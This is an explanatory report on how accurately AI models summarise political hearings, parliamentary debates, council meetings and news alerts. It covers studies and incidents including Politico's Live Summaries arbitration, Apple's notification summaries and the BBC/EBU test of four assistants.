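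Fernandes and colleagues tested ChatGPT on public hearings, which are closer to press conferences. They used 206 hearings held by Brazil's Chamber of Deputies between 2021 and 2024, where deputies and invited guests discussed subjects such as vaccination mandates and offshore wind farms. They asked ChatGPT to list the participants in each hearing and their relevant opinions, then compared its list with the opinions in an article on the same hearing by the Chamber's own news agency.

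On average, ChatGPT recovered 44.9% of the opinions in the journalist's article (recall), and only 24.8% of the opinions it listed appeared in the article (precision). These low figures partly reflect a difference in news judgement. A journalist with space for about ten opinions leaves out many that are true and relevant. ChatGPT listed 4,238 opinions in all, about twice as many as the 2,203 in the articles, so many of them could not have had a match. Still, a reader who relied on ChatGPT's list would have missed more than half of the opinions the journalist thought worth reporting.

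In a separate accuracy check, software matched each of the 4,238 opinions with the four most similar passages in that participant's own speeches, and a consultant from the Chamber decided whether those passages supported it. They did not support 504 of the opinions (11.9%), or two or three per hearing. This is an upper limit, because the software may have missed a passage that did support the opinion. Some of the unsupported opinions were factually wrong, and others were ones ChatGPT had attributed to the wrong participant. GPT-4o also misattributed opinions when the researchers used it to extract them from the short news articles, which suggests that long transcripts are not the only cause.

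Fernandes and colleagues also tried to filter out the errors automatically. With their strictest instructions, GPT-4o caught 458 of the 504 unsupported opinions but also rejected 812 correct ones, more than a fifth of the total. A newsroom might accept that, since losing a true statement usually does less harm than printing a false one. The researchers thought it would be better to separate each participant's words before summarising them, so that the model couldn't attribute one person's opinion to another.

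### Which speakers disappear

A debate summary that leaves out a speaker can mislead readers about who took part and what they disagreed about. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, measured such omissions in summaries of European Parliament debates. They took 1,242 speeches from 50 debates held in 2005 and 2006, a period for which the Parliament had published official English translations. Five models summarised each debate: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3. Each model used four methods on both the original and translated transcripts, which produced 2,000 summaries in total.

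Scores that compare whole texts miss swapped speakers, much as they miss a dropped "not". The researchers showed this with a made-up debate in which John supports spending more money on doughnuts, Paul calls it a waste, and Ringo would rather have pastries. If a summary swaps John's and Paul's opinions, the score barely changes.

The researchers' solution was to score each speaker separately:

1. A model writes a summary of the debate.
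2. A different model, Qwen3, sees only this summary and reconstructs what a given speaker said: the issues, positions, arguments and proposals.
3. Software compares the reconstruction with the speaker's original speech.
4. The first three steps give a score for every speaker, and researchers can then compare speakers by order, language or party.

If the summary attributes Paul's opinion to John, the reconstruction of John's speech will contain Paul's opinion and match the original poorly. Ringo's speech can't be reconstructed if the summary omits him.

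| Summary of the made-up debate | Score for the whole text | Average score by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The accurate paraphrase ranks last on the whole-text score, below two seriously misleading summaries. It ranks above them on the score by speaker, but only by a small margin, so the method is still better for comparing large groups of speeches than for judging one summary.

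The comparison in step 3 uses BERTScore, which converts each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context and looks for the closest match in the other text. It gives two results:

recall = average closeness of each word in the speech to its best match in the reconstruction

precision = average closeness of each word in the reconstruction to its best match in the speech

Recall falls when the summary omits part of a speech. Precision falls when the summary credits the speaker with something that isn't in the speech. If a speaker makes four points and the summary reports one of them accurately, precision is high and recall is low. If it adds a point made by someone else, precision falls too. The overall score combines the two:

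score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Three experts checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate, so most of the missing information was lost in the summary rather than in the reconstruction.

Speaking order made the biggest difference. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's scores, where s is the score and t is the speaker's place in the debate, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end:

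log(s / (1 − s)) = a + b × t + c × t²

For Claude Sonnet 4, a is −0.174, b is −4.410 and c is 3.311. For a speaker halfway through the debate, the right-hand side is −0.174 − 2.205 + 0.828 = −1.551, which gives a score of 0.17. The first speaker's score is 0.46. The table shows the scores from these equations for the ordinary method, which summarises the whole transcript at once, and for one that groups the speeches by theme.

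| Model | Ordinary: first | Ordinary: middle | Ordinary: last | By theme: first | By theme: middle | By theme: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

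With the ordinary method, the Claude models favoured early speakers and the small models favoured late ones. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 left out many of the middle speakers. GPT-5 treated speakers much more equally than the other models. If the same happens with press conferences, a summary is more likely to omit an important answer given halfway through than the opening statement.

Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers did not reduce the bias. The instruction seems to have made GPT-5's bias worse, since a middle speaker's score, calculated from the equations, was 0.28 with the instruction and 0.42 without it. Perhaps the model mentioned more people and reported less of what each had said.

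Grouping by theme worked better. The model first summarises each speech under fixed headings, including issues, positions, arguments and proposals. It then combines the summaries under each heading and writes the debate summary from the results. This made scores more even across the speaking order for every model, but partly by lowering those of the first speakers. With Claude Haiku, scores rose by 0.03 for middle speakers and fell by 0.09 for first speakers. Gemma 3's scores became more even mainly because it represented all the speakers badly. When the small models skipped the combining step and wrote the final text directly from the separate speech summaries, late speakers' advantage grew. Phi-4's last speakers scored 0.55, compared with 0.08 for those in the middle. A better model would help a publisher more than a better procedure.

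Language had a smaller effect. Speeches in languages with less material online scored lower than English ones, and the researchers were surprised that official translations did not help. They suggest that the translations may have lost information, because the Parliament often translated through a third language. The scoring could also be at fault, because the software compared every English reconstruction with the speech in its original language, and it probably matches words less accurately in Maltese than in French. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and had few speeches in the rarest languages, so the effect of language is their least certain result.

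The Claude models also represented left-of-centre parties more completely than other parties, and so did Phi-4 once grouping had reduced the effect of speaking order. The difference was mainly in recall, meaning that the summaries included more of what left-of-centre speakers had said. The researchers did not find that the summaries invented more about other speakers. But precision is hard to interpret here. A speaker whom the summary ignores gets a precision of 1, because the summary contains nothing false about them, so a model can look accurate about a party by leaving its members out.

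Only a reader who knows the list of speakers can tell that a summary has left half of them out.

### Whether a summary keeps the balance of the argument

A summary can mention every speaker and still misrepresent how much opposition a proposal met. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, tried to measure this by mapping the arguments in a debate and, separately, those in its summary.

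Members of the European Parliament debate resolutions made up of numbered paragraphs, each containing a proposal. The map shows every paragraph and every argument a speaker makes as a point. A language model classifies each argument as supporting, attacking or unrelated to a proposal or another argument. An argument against an objection to a proposal counts in the proposal's favour.

The method then gives each proposal a strength between 0 and 1. A proposal starts at 0.5 and each speaker's argument at 0.2. Suppose that two arguments support a proposal and three attack it, with no links among the arguments themselves. The method combines the arguments on each side so that every extra one adds a little less:

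support = 1 − 0.8² = 0.36

attack = 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

The attacks are stronger, so the proposal's strength falls below its starting point:

0.5 − 0.5 × (0.488 − 0.36) = 0.436

Now suppose that a summary keeps both supporting arguments but only one of the attacks:

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.36 − 0.2) = 0.58

The proposal has gone from slightly opposed to slightly supported, although the summary contains no false statement.

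The researchers used five measures to compare the two maps for each of two debates. Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku each summarised both debates.

| Measure | Meaning | Debate 1: Sonnet | Debate 1: Haiku | Debate 2: Sonnet | Debate 2: Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument relevance | Share of speakers' arguments that connect to any proposal (1.00 in both original debates) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
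| Pro-con ratio | Average share of a proposal's connected arguments that favour it (0.53 and 0.50 in the originals) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| D-preferability consistency | Share of proposals with the same status under an all-or-nothing test, which requires an answer to every attack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Balance consistency | Share of proposals that stay on the same side of 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
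| ε-accuracy | Share of proposals whose strength stays within 0.1 of the original | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The perfect scores on the all-or-nothing test mean nothing, because no proposal passed it in the first place. The last two measures are more informative. No proposal in Haiku's summary of the second debate kept roughly its original strength. The seven that the researchers list had strengths between 0.47 and 0.60 in the debate and between 0.82 and 1.00 in the summary. A reader would have concluded that members broadly agreed on matters they had disputed. All four summaries had BERTScores between 0.82 and 0.84, so that measure barely distinguished them.

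One of the seven proposals was for the European Commission and member states to continue a programme called Better Regulation. Its strength was 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. Haiku's summary kept three direct supporting arguments and one attack, while Sonnet's kept five supporting arguments and six attacks.

The low figures for balance consistency probably make the problem look worse than it is. Many proposals had a strength of almost exactly 0.5, so a tiny change could move them to the other side of 0.5. In Sonnet's summary of the first debate, 52% of proposals stayed within 0.1 of their original strength but only 26% kept the same balance, so at least a quarter of all proposals changed balance after only a small change in strength.

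The maps are also unreliable. Claude Haiku, which drew them, classified only 68% of test pairs of arguments correctly. People find the task hard too, and the human annotators agreed with each other on 76.6%. Some links in the Better Regulation example look doubtful. One of the attacks in Sonnet's summary consists of statistics on global inequality, which have little to do with whether to continue a programme of regulatory reform. The study covers only two debates, so it can't establish how often summaries distort the balance of an argument. It does offer a plausible explanation of how they do it, which is that objections to a proposal are often scattered among minor speakers whom a summary tends to drop.

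### Local government meetings

Newer chatbots did better on a more ordinary task, summarizing local government meetings. *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports a test on transcripts and minutes from Clayton County in Georgia, Cleveland, and Long Beach in New York. The team asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity Pro for summaries of about 200 and about 500 words, using three prompts for each length. They ran every prompt five times because the answers varied, and compared the results with human-written summaries.

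The short summaries from every chatbot except Gemini were better than the human ones, with more facts and almost no hallucinations. The simplest prompt, just a request for a short summary of the document, produced the most accurate results. The long summaries were much worse, with only about half the facts in the human versions and more hallucinations than the short ones.

Coverage may have dropped partly because a person writing a 500-word summary for comparison can include more facts for a chatbot to miss. That can't explain the extra hallucinations, but a longer summary gives a model more chances to make mistakes and may draw on parts of the meeting that are harder to follow. CJR recommended using the tools for short summaries, checking the facts, and never publishing the long summaries.

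ChatGPT-4o was the most reliable of the four, with fewer than 1% of its facts wrong or invented. The French figures count whole summaries that contain errors. If each ChatGPT-4o summary contains 15 facts, the calculation used for the browser summaries gives about 14% with at least one error (1 − 0.99¹⁵), and the true rate should again be lower. Even 14% would be a clear improvement on the 19 out of 50 for ChatGPT in 2023, though council meetings have less sarcasm and fewer interruptions than presidential debates.

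The human summaries took three or four hours each, while the chatbots' took about a minute. Many council meetings have no reporter present, so without a machine summary they would often get no coverage. That is a good reason to use these tools to find stories and have a reporter then make calls and check the facts, as the San Francisco Chronicle does.

### Politico's live summaries

Politico, an American political news outlet, published machine summaries of live events without that step. Its Live Summaries feature put them on the home page during the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate. The PEN Guild, the union for Politico's journalists, objected that the company had broken their contract, which required 60 days' notice of certain new AI tools and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. An arbitrator ruled for the union on November 26, 2025.

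According to PEN Guild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator found that Politico's AI summaries contained factual errors, lacked context and broke its style rules. Politico ran them near the top of its home page without human editing and did not correct them. The arbitrator wrote that AI, as used in these cases, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output", meaning accuracy and reliability. The ruling also covered a tool that wrote policy reports for subscribers.

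The trade publication MediaPost gives a slightly different account, in which editors had control over the live tool but could barely keep up with its updates. The practical result may have been much the same, because an editor who has to check each summary before the next one arrives has little time to replay what a candidate said.

Before the hearing, the PEN Guild had complained that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars. Speakers at conventions and debates often use loaded phrases, and a faithful summary may need to report them. But a summary that leaves out the quotation marks also misattributes the phrase, because readers will take it as Politico's own description.

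Politico's editors did not defend the tools as accurate but argued that experiments with AI should not have to meet the editorial standards in the contract, according to Roush (2025) in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*, which draws on Nieman Lab's coverage. Their argument is reasonable for a test inside the company but much weaker for text on a public home page, where readers who see Politico's name have no reason to expect a lower standard.

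The case shows that Politico, a well-known outlet, published faulty machine summaries of major political events, but it does not show how many were wrong or how many people they misled. The arbitrator had to decide whether Politico had broken a contract, so he did not need an error rate, and the public account of his findings comes mainly from the side that won. After months of further negotiation, Politico agreed to shut down the report-writing tool and not to bring back Live Summaries, according to PEN Guild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

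## Apple's summaries of news alerts

In late 2024, Apple's software summarized news alerts from the BBC and the New York Times on people's phones. Unlike Politico, which chose to publish its machine summaries and could take them down, the two news organizations had no control over the summaries Apple produced. They couldn't see them or send a correction to the people who had read them.

The feature is part of Apple Intelligence, a set of AI tools for newer iPhones, iPads and Macs. When several alerts from one app are waiting, the software can replace them on the lock screen with one short summary that separates the items with semicolons. Apple released the feature in the United States in October 2024 and in Britain on December 11.

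### From the launch to the suspension

Fowler (2025), a technology columnist at the Washington Post, noticed false summaries while testing the feature before and after its American release. According to one, Donald Trump had endorsed Tim Walz, a Democrat, for president. Few readers would have believed that, but later errors were more plausible. On November 21 a summary of three New York Times alerts began with "Netanyahu arrested", and Ken Schwencke, a journalist at the investigative news site ProPublica, posted a screenshot of it. The BBC could not verify the screenshot, and the Times declined to comment.

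In the week of the British launch, a summary of BBC News alerts began with "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself. The summary's other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment.

The following week, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) called on Apple to remove the feature. According to Silicon UK's *Journalism Group Calls On Apple To Remove AI Feature*, RSF said the software had proved unreliable in less than 48 hours. In a statement quoted by 9to5Mac, Vincent Berthier, RSF's head of technology, argued that "facts can't be decided by a roll of the dice". This argument is weak because a language model also picks its words by probability when it writes an accurate summary. The important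 question is how often the summaries are wrong, and Apple had not published an error rate.

The BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* describes two more false summaries, both from January 3, 2025. One named Littler as world champion hours before he was due to play in the final. The other, sent to some users of the BBC Sport app, stated that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. It also correctly listed Littler as one of the two finalists, so someone who saw both summaries could have read on the same day that he had won the final and that he was about to play in it.

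| Outlet | What it had reported | Apple's summary | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest | "Netanyahu arrested" | A warrant became an arrest |
| BBC News | Mangione had an angry outburst outside court | "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" | The suspect in a shooting became a man who had shot himself |
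| BBC News | Littler had won his semi-final | "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" | One match became the whole tournament |
| BBC Sport | João Lucas Reis da Silva, a Brazilian, had affected his sport by being open about being gay | "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" | A famous Spanish player replaced him |

The first three summaries have the right person and the wrong event. The fourth has roughly the right event and the wrong person.

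Apple first responded to the BBC's concerns on January 6, when it promised an update that would show more clearly which alerts were machine summaries. Berthier objected that this "just transfers the responsibility to users". Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of the Guardian, called the technology "out of control", and the National Union of Journalists asked Apple to remove it.

On January 15 Fowler received this summary of Washington Post alerts, quoted in full in Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines*: "Pete Hegseth fired; Trump tariffs impact inflation; Pam Bondi and Marco Rubio confirmed." Trump had chosen all three people for his cabinet but had not yet taken office. The next day Apple released a test version of iOS 18.3, an iPhone software update, that turned off summaries for all news and entertainment apps.

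### How a headline goes wrong

A news alert is already a summary, written in perhaps 20 words by a journalist who knows the story. Apple's software then reduces those words to four or five. It works only from the text of the alerts, so it can't use the article to resolve ambiguous wording.

The Mangione case shows how this can fail. The BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* compares the BBC's own alert with Apple's summary. The 19-word alert began "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry outburst outside court" and went on to mention his fight against extradition. Apple's summary was four words, "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". In the alert, the three words "CEO shooting suspect" mean that police suspect Mangione of shooting a chief executive, whom the alert doesn't name. The model may have dropped "CEO" and "suspect" and made a sentence from what remained,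 Mangione and a shooting. This explanation is a guess, since the stack may have held other alerts about Mangione.

A person shortening the same headline would probably have known the story. Mangione became famous only in December 2024, almost certainly after the model had finished its main training, so the model could not have used knowledge from training to catch the error. Such knowledge may instead have caused the Nadal error, in which the summary called a Spanish tennis player Brazilian. If the alert described a Brazilian player without naming him, the model may have supplied the name of a famous player, much as an older model put "Nigel" after "UKIP leader". Nadal's name might also have come from the alert itself or from another alert in the stack.

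Willison (2024), a software developer, understood that the summaries came from a small model running on the phone. Apple (2024) describes this model as having about 3 billion parameters, compressed to an average of 3.7 bits each. The parameters therefore take up about 1.4 gigabytes (3 billion × 3.7 / 8), which is small enough for a phone. Running the model there helps protect privacy because people's messages don't have to leave the device.

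Apple then trained adapters, small sets of extra parameters, for summarising emails, messages and notifications. It trained them on summaries written by its larger models, after filtering out the poor ones. Apple had graders score 750 summaries for each use on five qualities. A summary was "good" only if it did well on all five and "poor" if it did badly on any one. Apple reported that its model did better overall than a comparable one, but acknowledged that summaries "occasionally remove important nuance".

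A summariser can outperform a comparable model and still not be good enough for news. Apple designed the test to represent everything its features would summarise, and most of what arrives on a phone matters less than a news headline. If a summary garbles a message about dinner, the two people involved can easily clear up any confusion.

Stacking alerts also makes a false summary more likely. If, for illustration, the model got 2% of single alerts badly wrong and the errors were independent, a stack of three would have about a 6% chance (1 − 0.98³) of containing at least one such error. The reader can't tell which item is false, and the accurate items beside it may make it more believable.

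### An error under the outlet's logo

The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* pointed out that the false headlines appeared next to news organisations' own logos. A small icon was the only sign that Apple's software had rewritten the text. Someone who saw the Mangione summary had good reason to think the BBC had reported that he had shot himself. Surveys suggest that readers partly blame the named outlet for a machine's mistakes.

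Many of those readers probably read only the summary. Apple describes the feature as making long or stacked notifications "easier to understand at a glance". People can still expand the stack to read the original alerts, but the summary is meant to save them from having to.

Willison concluded that companies should not let a language model summarise headlines without human review. That is hard when each phone generates its own summary. If the BBC sends ten alerts in a day, and a stack can be any unbroken run of two or more, there are 45 possible stacks. The BBC Sport app adds many more because people choose which sports to follow. No editor could read all the resulting summaries. Human review would be practical only if someone wrote one short version of each alert and sent the same text to every phone.

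The outlet can't easily correct an error either. It doesn't know which phones showed the false summary, and if it sends everyone a new alert, the same software may condense that one too. Several journalists also made small mistakes when they retold this story, but their articles stay in one place, where anyone can check them and the publisher can still correct them. The BBC's own report on the calls to withdraw the feature, and later Straight Arrow News, said an Apple summary had named Littler the winner before the tournament began, when only the final was still to come. Silicon Republic's *Apple to update AI feature after BBC issues complaint* turned "shoots himself" into a death by suicide.

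The same privacy prevents outsiders from counting the errors. The public evidence is perhaps ten false summaries, mostly known from screenshots that journalists or readers happened to take. These are surely not a representative sample, since people are more likely to share a false report of an arrest or a shooting than a dull mistake. Users could report bad summaries to Apple, but the company did not disclose how many reports it received. The cases show that serious errors reached readers under the names of trusted news outlets, but not how often the summaries were wrong or how many people saw each error.

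### Italics, a warning and a switch

Suspending the feature for news apps removed the errors there, but summaries of emails and messages continued, so the software could presumably still condense a newsletter that arrived by email. Fowler reports that Apple put the remaining summaries in italics, warned more clearly that they could be wrong, and let people turn summaries off for an app directly from the lock screen.

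None of these changes makes a summary more accurate. Italics show readers who know what they mean that software has rewritten the text, but they appear on true and false summaries alike. The switch helps people who already distrust the feature, but someone who has just believed a false summary has no reason to use it.

RSF wanted Apple to keep news summaries off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. Neither a summariser nor a newsroom could meet that standard. Mantia (2025), in *AI Summaries*, suggested a simpler solution: show the beginning of each original headline and cut off the rest. The first eight words of the BBC's alert, "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry outburst", are incomplete but true. Cutting can also mislead, because "Fuel tax to rise in January, opposition claims" would present a claim as fact if it lost its last two words. Publishers can guard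 against that by putting the essential words first, but they have no comparable protection against a model that rewrites their headlines.

### The return of news summaries

Apple switched news summaries back on in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that Apple said it had improved them and addressed problems that could cause confusion about headlines. A pop-up asked users which categories of apps they wanted summaries for. Those who chose news saw a red warning, quoted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." The summaries were in italics, with a label attributing them to Apple Intelligence.

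Asking users first is an improvement, because fewer people probably get the summaries and those who do have seen a warning. But the warning, in red text, appears during set-up, perhaps months before a false alert arrives. Following its advice also defeats the purpose of the feature, because a person who verifies every summary has to read all the original alerts.

Odd summaries soon reappeared. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* described examples from the test version as ranging from funny to confusing, but Apple kept the feature in the finished iOS 26, released in September 2025. News summaries were still available, with the red warning, in August 2026 (Pearl, 2026, *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News*).

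The closest thing to an independent test is *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), by AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates AI systems. It gave Apple's on-device model 900 short texts that left a fact about someone unclear. One text described two clients who took a medical test and reported one positive result, without identifying which client it belonged to. The model's summary assigned the result to the client who was gay. The model invented such a link in 15% of cases, and 72% of those links followed a stereotype.

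This resembles the error in the Nadal summary, which attached a fact about one person to another. The model's small size doesn't fully explain the invented links, because Google's Gemma3-1B, a third as large, invented them in only 6% of the same cases. Better training could presumably have made Apple's model invent fewer links without making it bigger. Comparing each unfinished sentence with the source might also help, since that technique has made one model of about this size as faithful as a much larger one.

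The 15% comes from texts the researchers wrote to be ambiguous, and most headlines are clearer, so it is not an error rate for news alerts. The researchers also reached the model through Apple's tools for app developers, as AppleInsider notes, and the notification feature may behave differently because of its special training. Another part of the study used 200 real BBC headlines, but only to compare how summaries treated men's and women's names. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the summaries kept 80% of the women's first names and 69% of the men's. Checking those 200 summaries for accuracy would have given a much closer estimate of the error rate for news alerts.

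In 2026 Apple introduced a third generation of its models, developed with Google. Graders preferred the new 3-billion-parameter model's answers on 45.6% of general text prompts and its predecessor's on 23.3%. Newer devices can also run a 20-billion-parameter model, using 1 to 4 billion of its parameters at a time. The results Apple published with the announcement include none for notifications, though the new models may well summarize news more accurately.

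Pearl cites a Wall Street Journal report that Apple is also negotiating multiyear deals to pay publishers for news that its voice assistant, Siri, can use in its answers. If those deals include full articles, Siri would have the context that the alert summaries lacked, but it could still misreport the articles.

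## The broadcasters' test of four AI assistants

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and let the assistants use the broadcasters' own websites. Journalists judged that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. This figure is far higher than the share with serious factual errors because it also includes correct answers with missing or useless links.

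### How the test worked

The BBC organised the test with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. According to the BBC and EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the participating broadcasters came from 18 countries and worked in 14 languages. They used the same 30 core questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" and "Who is the Pope?" The organisers took these from real searches and preferred ones that most of the broadcasters had covered. They did not try to trick the assistants.

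Each prompt began by asking for the broadcaster's own material, for example "Use NPR sources where possible." Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies' software from their sites but lifted the blocks during the test. The broadcasters used the free version of each assistant with its default settings, as most people probably do. The Finnish broadcaster Yle ran the questions in both Finnish and Swedish, which brought the total to 23 sets of 30 questions. With four assistants, that made 2,760 possible answers. Removing refusals, failed attempts and answers that nobody was available to rate left 2,709. The main results exclude extra questions that some broadcasters asked about local or national news.

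In all, 271 journalists rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked for five kinds of problem and marked each as absent, minor or significant. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Staff at each broadcaster then checked every problem marked as significant. This check could remove false alarms but would rarely find an error the journalist had missed.

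| Criterion | What the journalists asked | Answers with a significant problem (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Do the cited pages support the claims? | 31 |
| Accuracy | Are the facts and direct quotations right? | 20 |
| Context | Does a non-expert get enough information to understand the answer? | 14 |
| Opinion and fact | Is it clear what is opinion, and whose? | 6 |
| Editorialising | Does the answer add a judgement that seems to come from the broadcaster? | 6 (of answers that used the broadcaster's content) |
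| Any of the five | | 45 |

### What the 45% includes

An answer counted towards the 45% if it had at least one significant problem of any kind. The ratings don't support the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), which gives 45% as the rate of misrepresentation. Sourcing problems were the most common, and an answer could fail on sourcing just because it didn't link to a specific page. Someone who reads a correct answer without such a link hasn't learned anything false about the news.

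Bad links matter mainly because they make other errors harder to catch, which raises the share of readers who miss them. In an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three of them. One of the other six was a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. Journalists reported that a single answer could take several hours to check, and hardly any reader would spend that long.

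Some sourcing problems did create false beliefs, usually about the outlet. Perplexity found nothing on 1tv.ge, the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB, about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. It concluded that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute," although GPB had not denied it. Three of the assistants also produced realistic links to pages that did not exist. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who followed such a link to its site on a divisive topic would think it had quietly deleted a story.

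Gemini's results also differ greatly from those of the other three assistants, which the average doesn't show. In the table below, the accuracy column covers only facts, and the quotation column covers only answers that contained direct quotations. These two columns and the context column come from the raw counts.

| Assistant | Any problem (%) | Sourcing (%) | Factual accuracy (%) | Quotations (%) | Context (%) |
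|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 | 16 | 11 | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 | 20 | 11 | 10 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 | 18 | 4 | 23 |
| Gemini | 76 | 72 | 14 | 20 | 13 |

Without Gemini, the share of answers with any significant problem drops from 45% to about 34%, and the share with a sourcing problem from 31% to 18%. Gemini had the fewest significant errors of fact, but its problems with quotations brought it level with the others on the combined accuracy measure, where all four were between 18% and 22%. Gemini's 76% is therefore a good reason to distrust its claims about its sources, but it doesn't show that Gemini got the news wrong twice as often as the others.

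Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made a wrong or unverifiable claim about its sources, such as "according to RTVE and other sources" with no link to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how that year's Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini credited CBC News with emphasising the role of climate change, but none of its five links led to CBC.

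Copilot was weak at providing context. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was because Copilot wrote the shortest answers, which seems likely, though long answers can also leave out something essential. ChatGPT's answer to VRT was that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to its source, researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the 219 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. A reader would think climate change had intensified 11% of the events, but the researchers' figure was 86% of those they studied in detail.

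### Which questions went worst and best

The BBC and EBU also listed the six questions whose answers most often had significant problems and the six whose answers had them least often. They left sourcing out of this comparison, so the percentages cover only problems with the content of the answers.

| Worst questions | % | Best questions | % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Trump was starting a trade war | 48 | Number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup | 9 |
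| Death toll of the Myanmar earthquake | 47 | Elon Musk's place of origin | 14 |
| Reasons for the American bombing of Yemen | 46 | Why two NASA astronauts had been stuck in space | 16 |
| Trump's method of calculating tariffs | 46 | Zelensky's reasons for not wearing suits | 16 |
| Whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator | 40 | Trump's reasons for wanting to buy Greenland | 16 |
| Whether climate change is improving | 38 | Whether Turkey belongs to the EU | 18 |

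The assistants did worst on questions about changing figures, complicated sequences of events, or matters of opinion. Copilot told Radio-Canada that the United States was matching its trading partners' tariffs. This was the White House's explanation, which several economists had rejected. An American government agency's model had given a 35% probability that the Myanmar earthquake had killed between 10,000 and 100,000 people. Gemini reported only that the agency had estimated the toll could exceed 10,000, so a reader could easily mistake one possible outcome for a forecast.

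The assistants sometimes gave outdated answers even to simple questions. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave at least one answer naming Francis as the current pope, though he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer included the date of Francis's death. A month after Portugal's 2025 parliamentary election, Copilot was asked who had won and gave the 2024 results.

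These two lists also allow a better estimate of how often the content of an answer was seriously flawed. The 12 percentages average 29.5%, and those for the other 18 questions must lie between 18% and 38%. If every question had about the same number of answers, the average for all 30 is at least

(12 × 29.5 + 18 × 18) / 30 = 22.6%

and at most

(12 × 29.5 + 18 × 38) / 30 = 34.6%.

So about 23% to 35% of answers had a significant problem other than sourcing. This range is closer to the error rate used in the formula than the 45% figure is. It may still be a little high, because it includes some loaded wording that breaks a broadcaster's impartiality rules without giving anyone a false belief.

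### Three altered quotations

Quotation marks mean that the words between them are exactly what someone said. A language model generates quotations the same way it generates the rest of its text, so they may not match the source. Of the 2,709 answers, 1,053 contained direct quotations. The quotations had significant problems in 128 answers, which is 12% of those with quotations and about 5% of the total. Copilot used the fewest quotations and had the lowest rate of problems.

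In the first example, ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had described Donald Trump's measures as a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, with only the adjective in quotation marks. The journalist who rated the answer thought ChatGPT had probably taken the phrase from these reports and extended the quotation to include the reporters' own words. The error is mild because the meaning hardly changes, but anyone who repeated the phrase as Trudeau's would be misquoting him.

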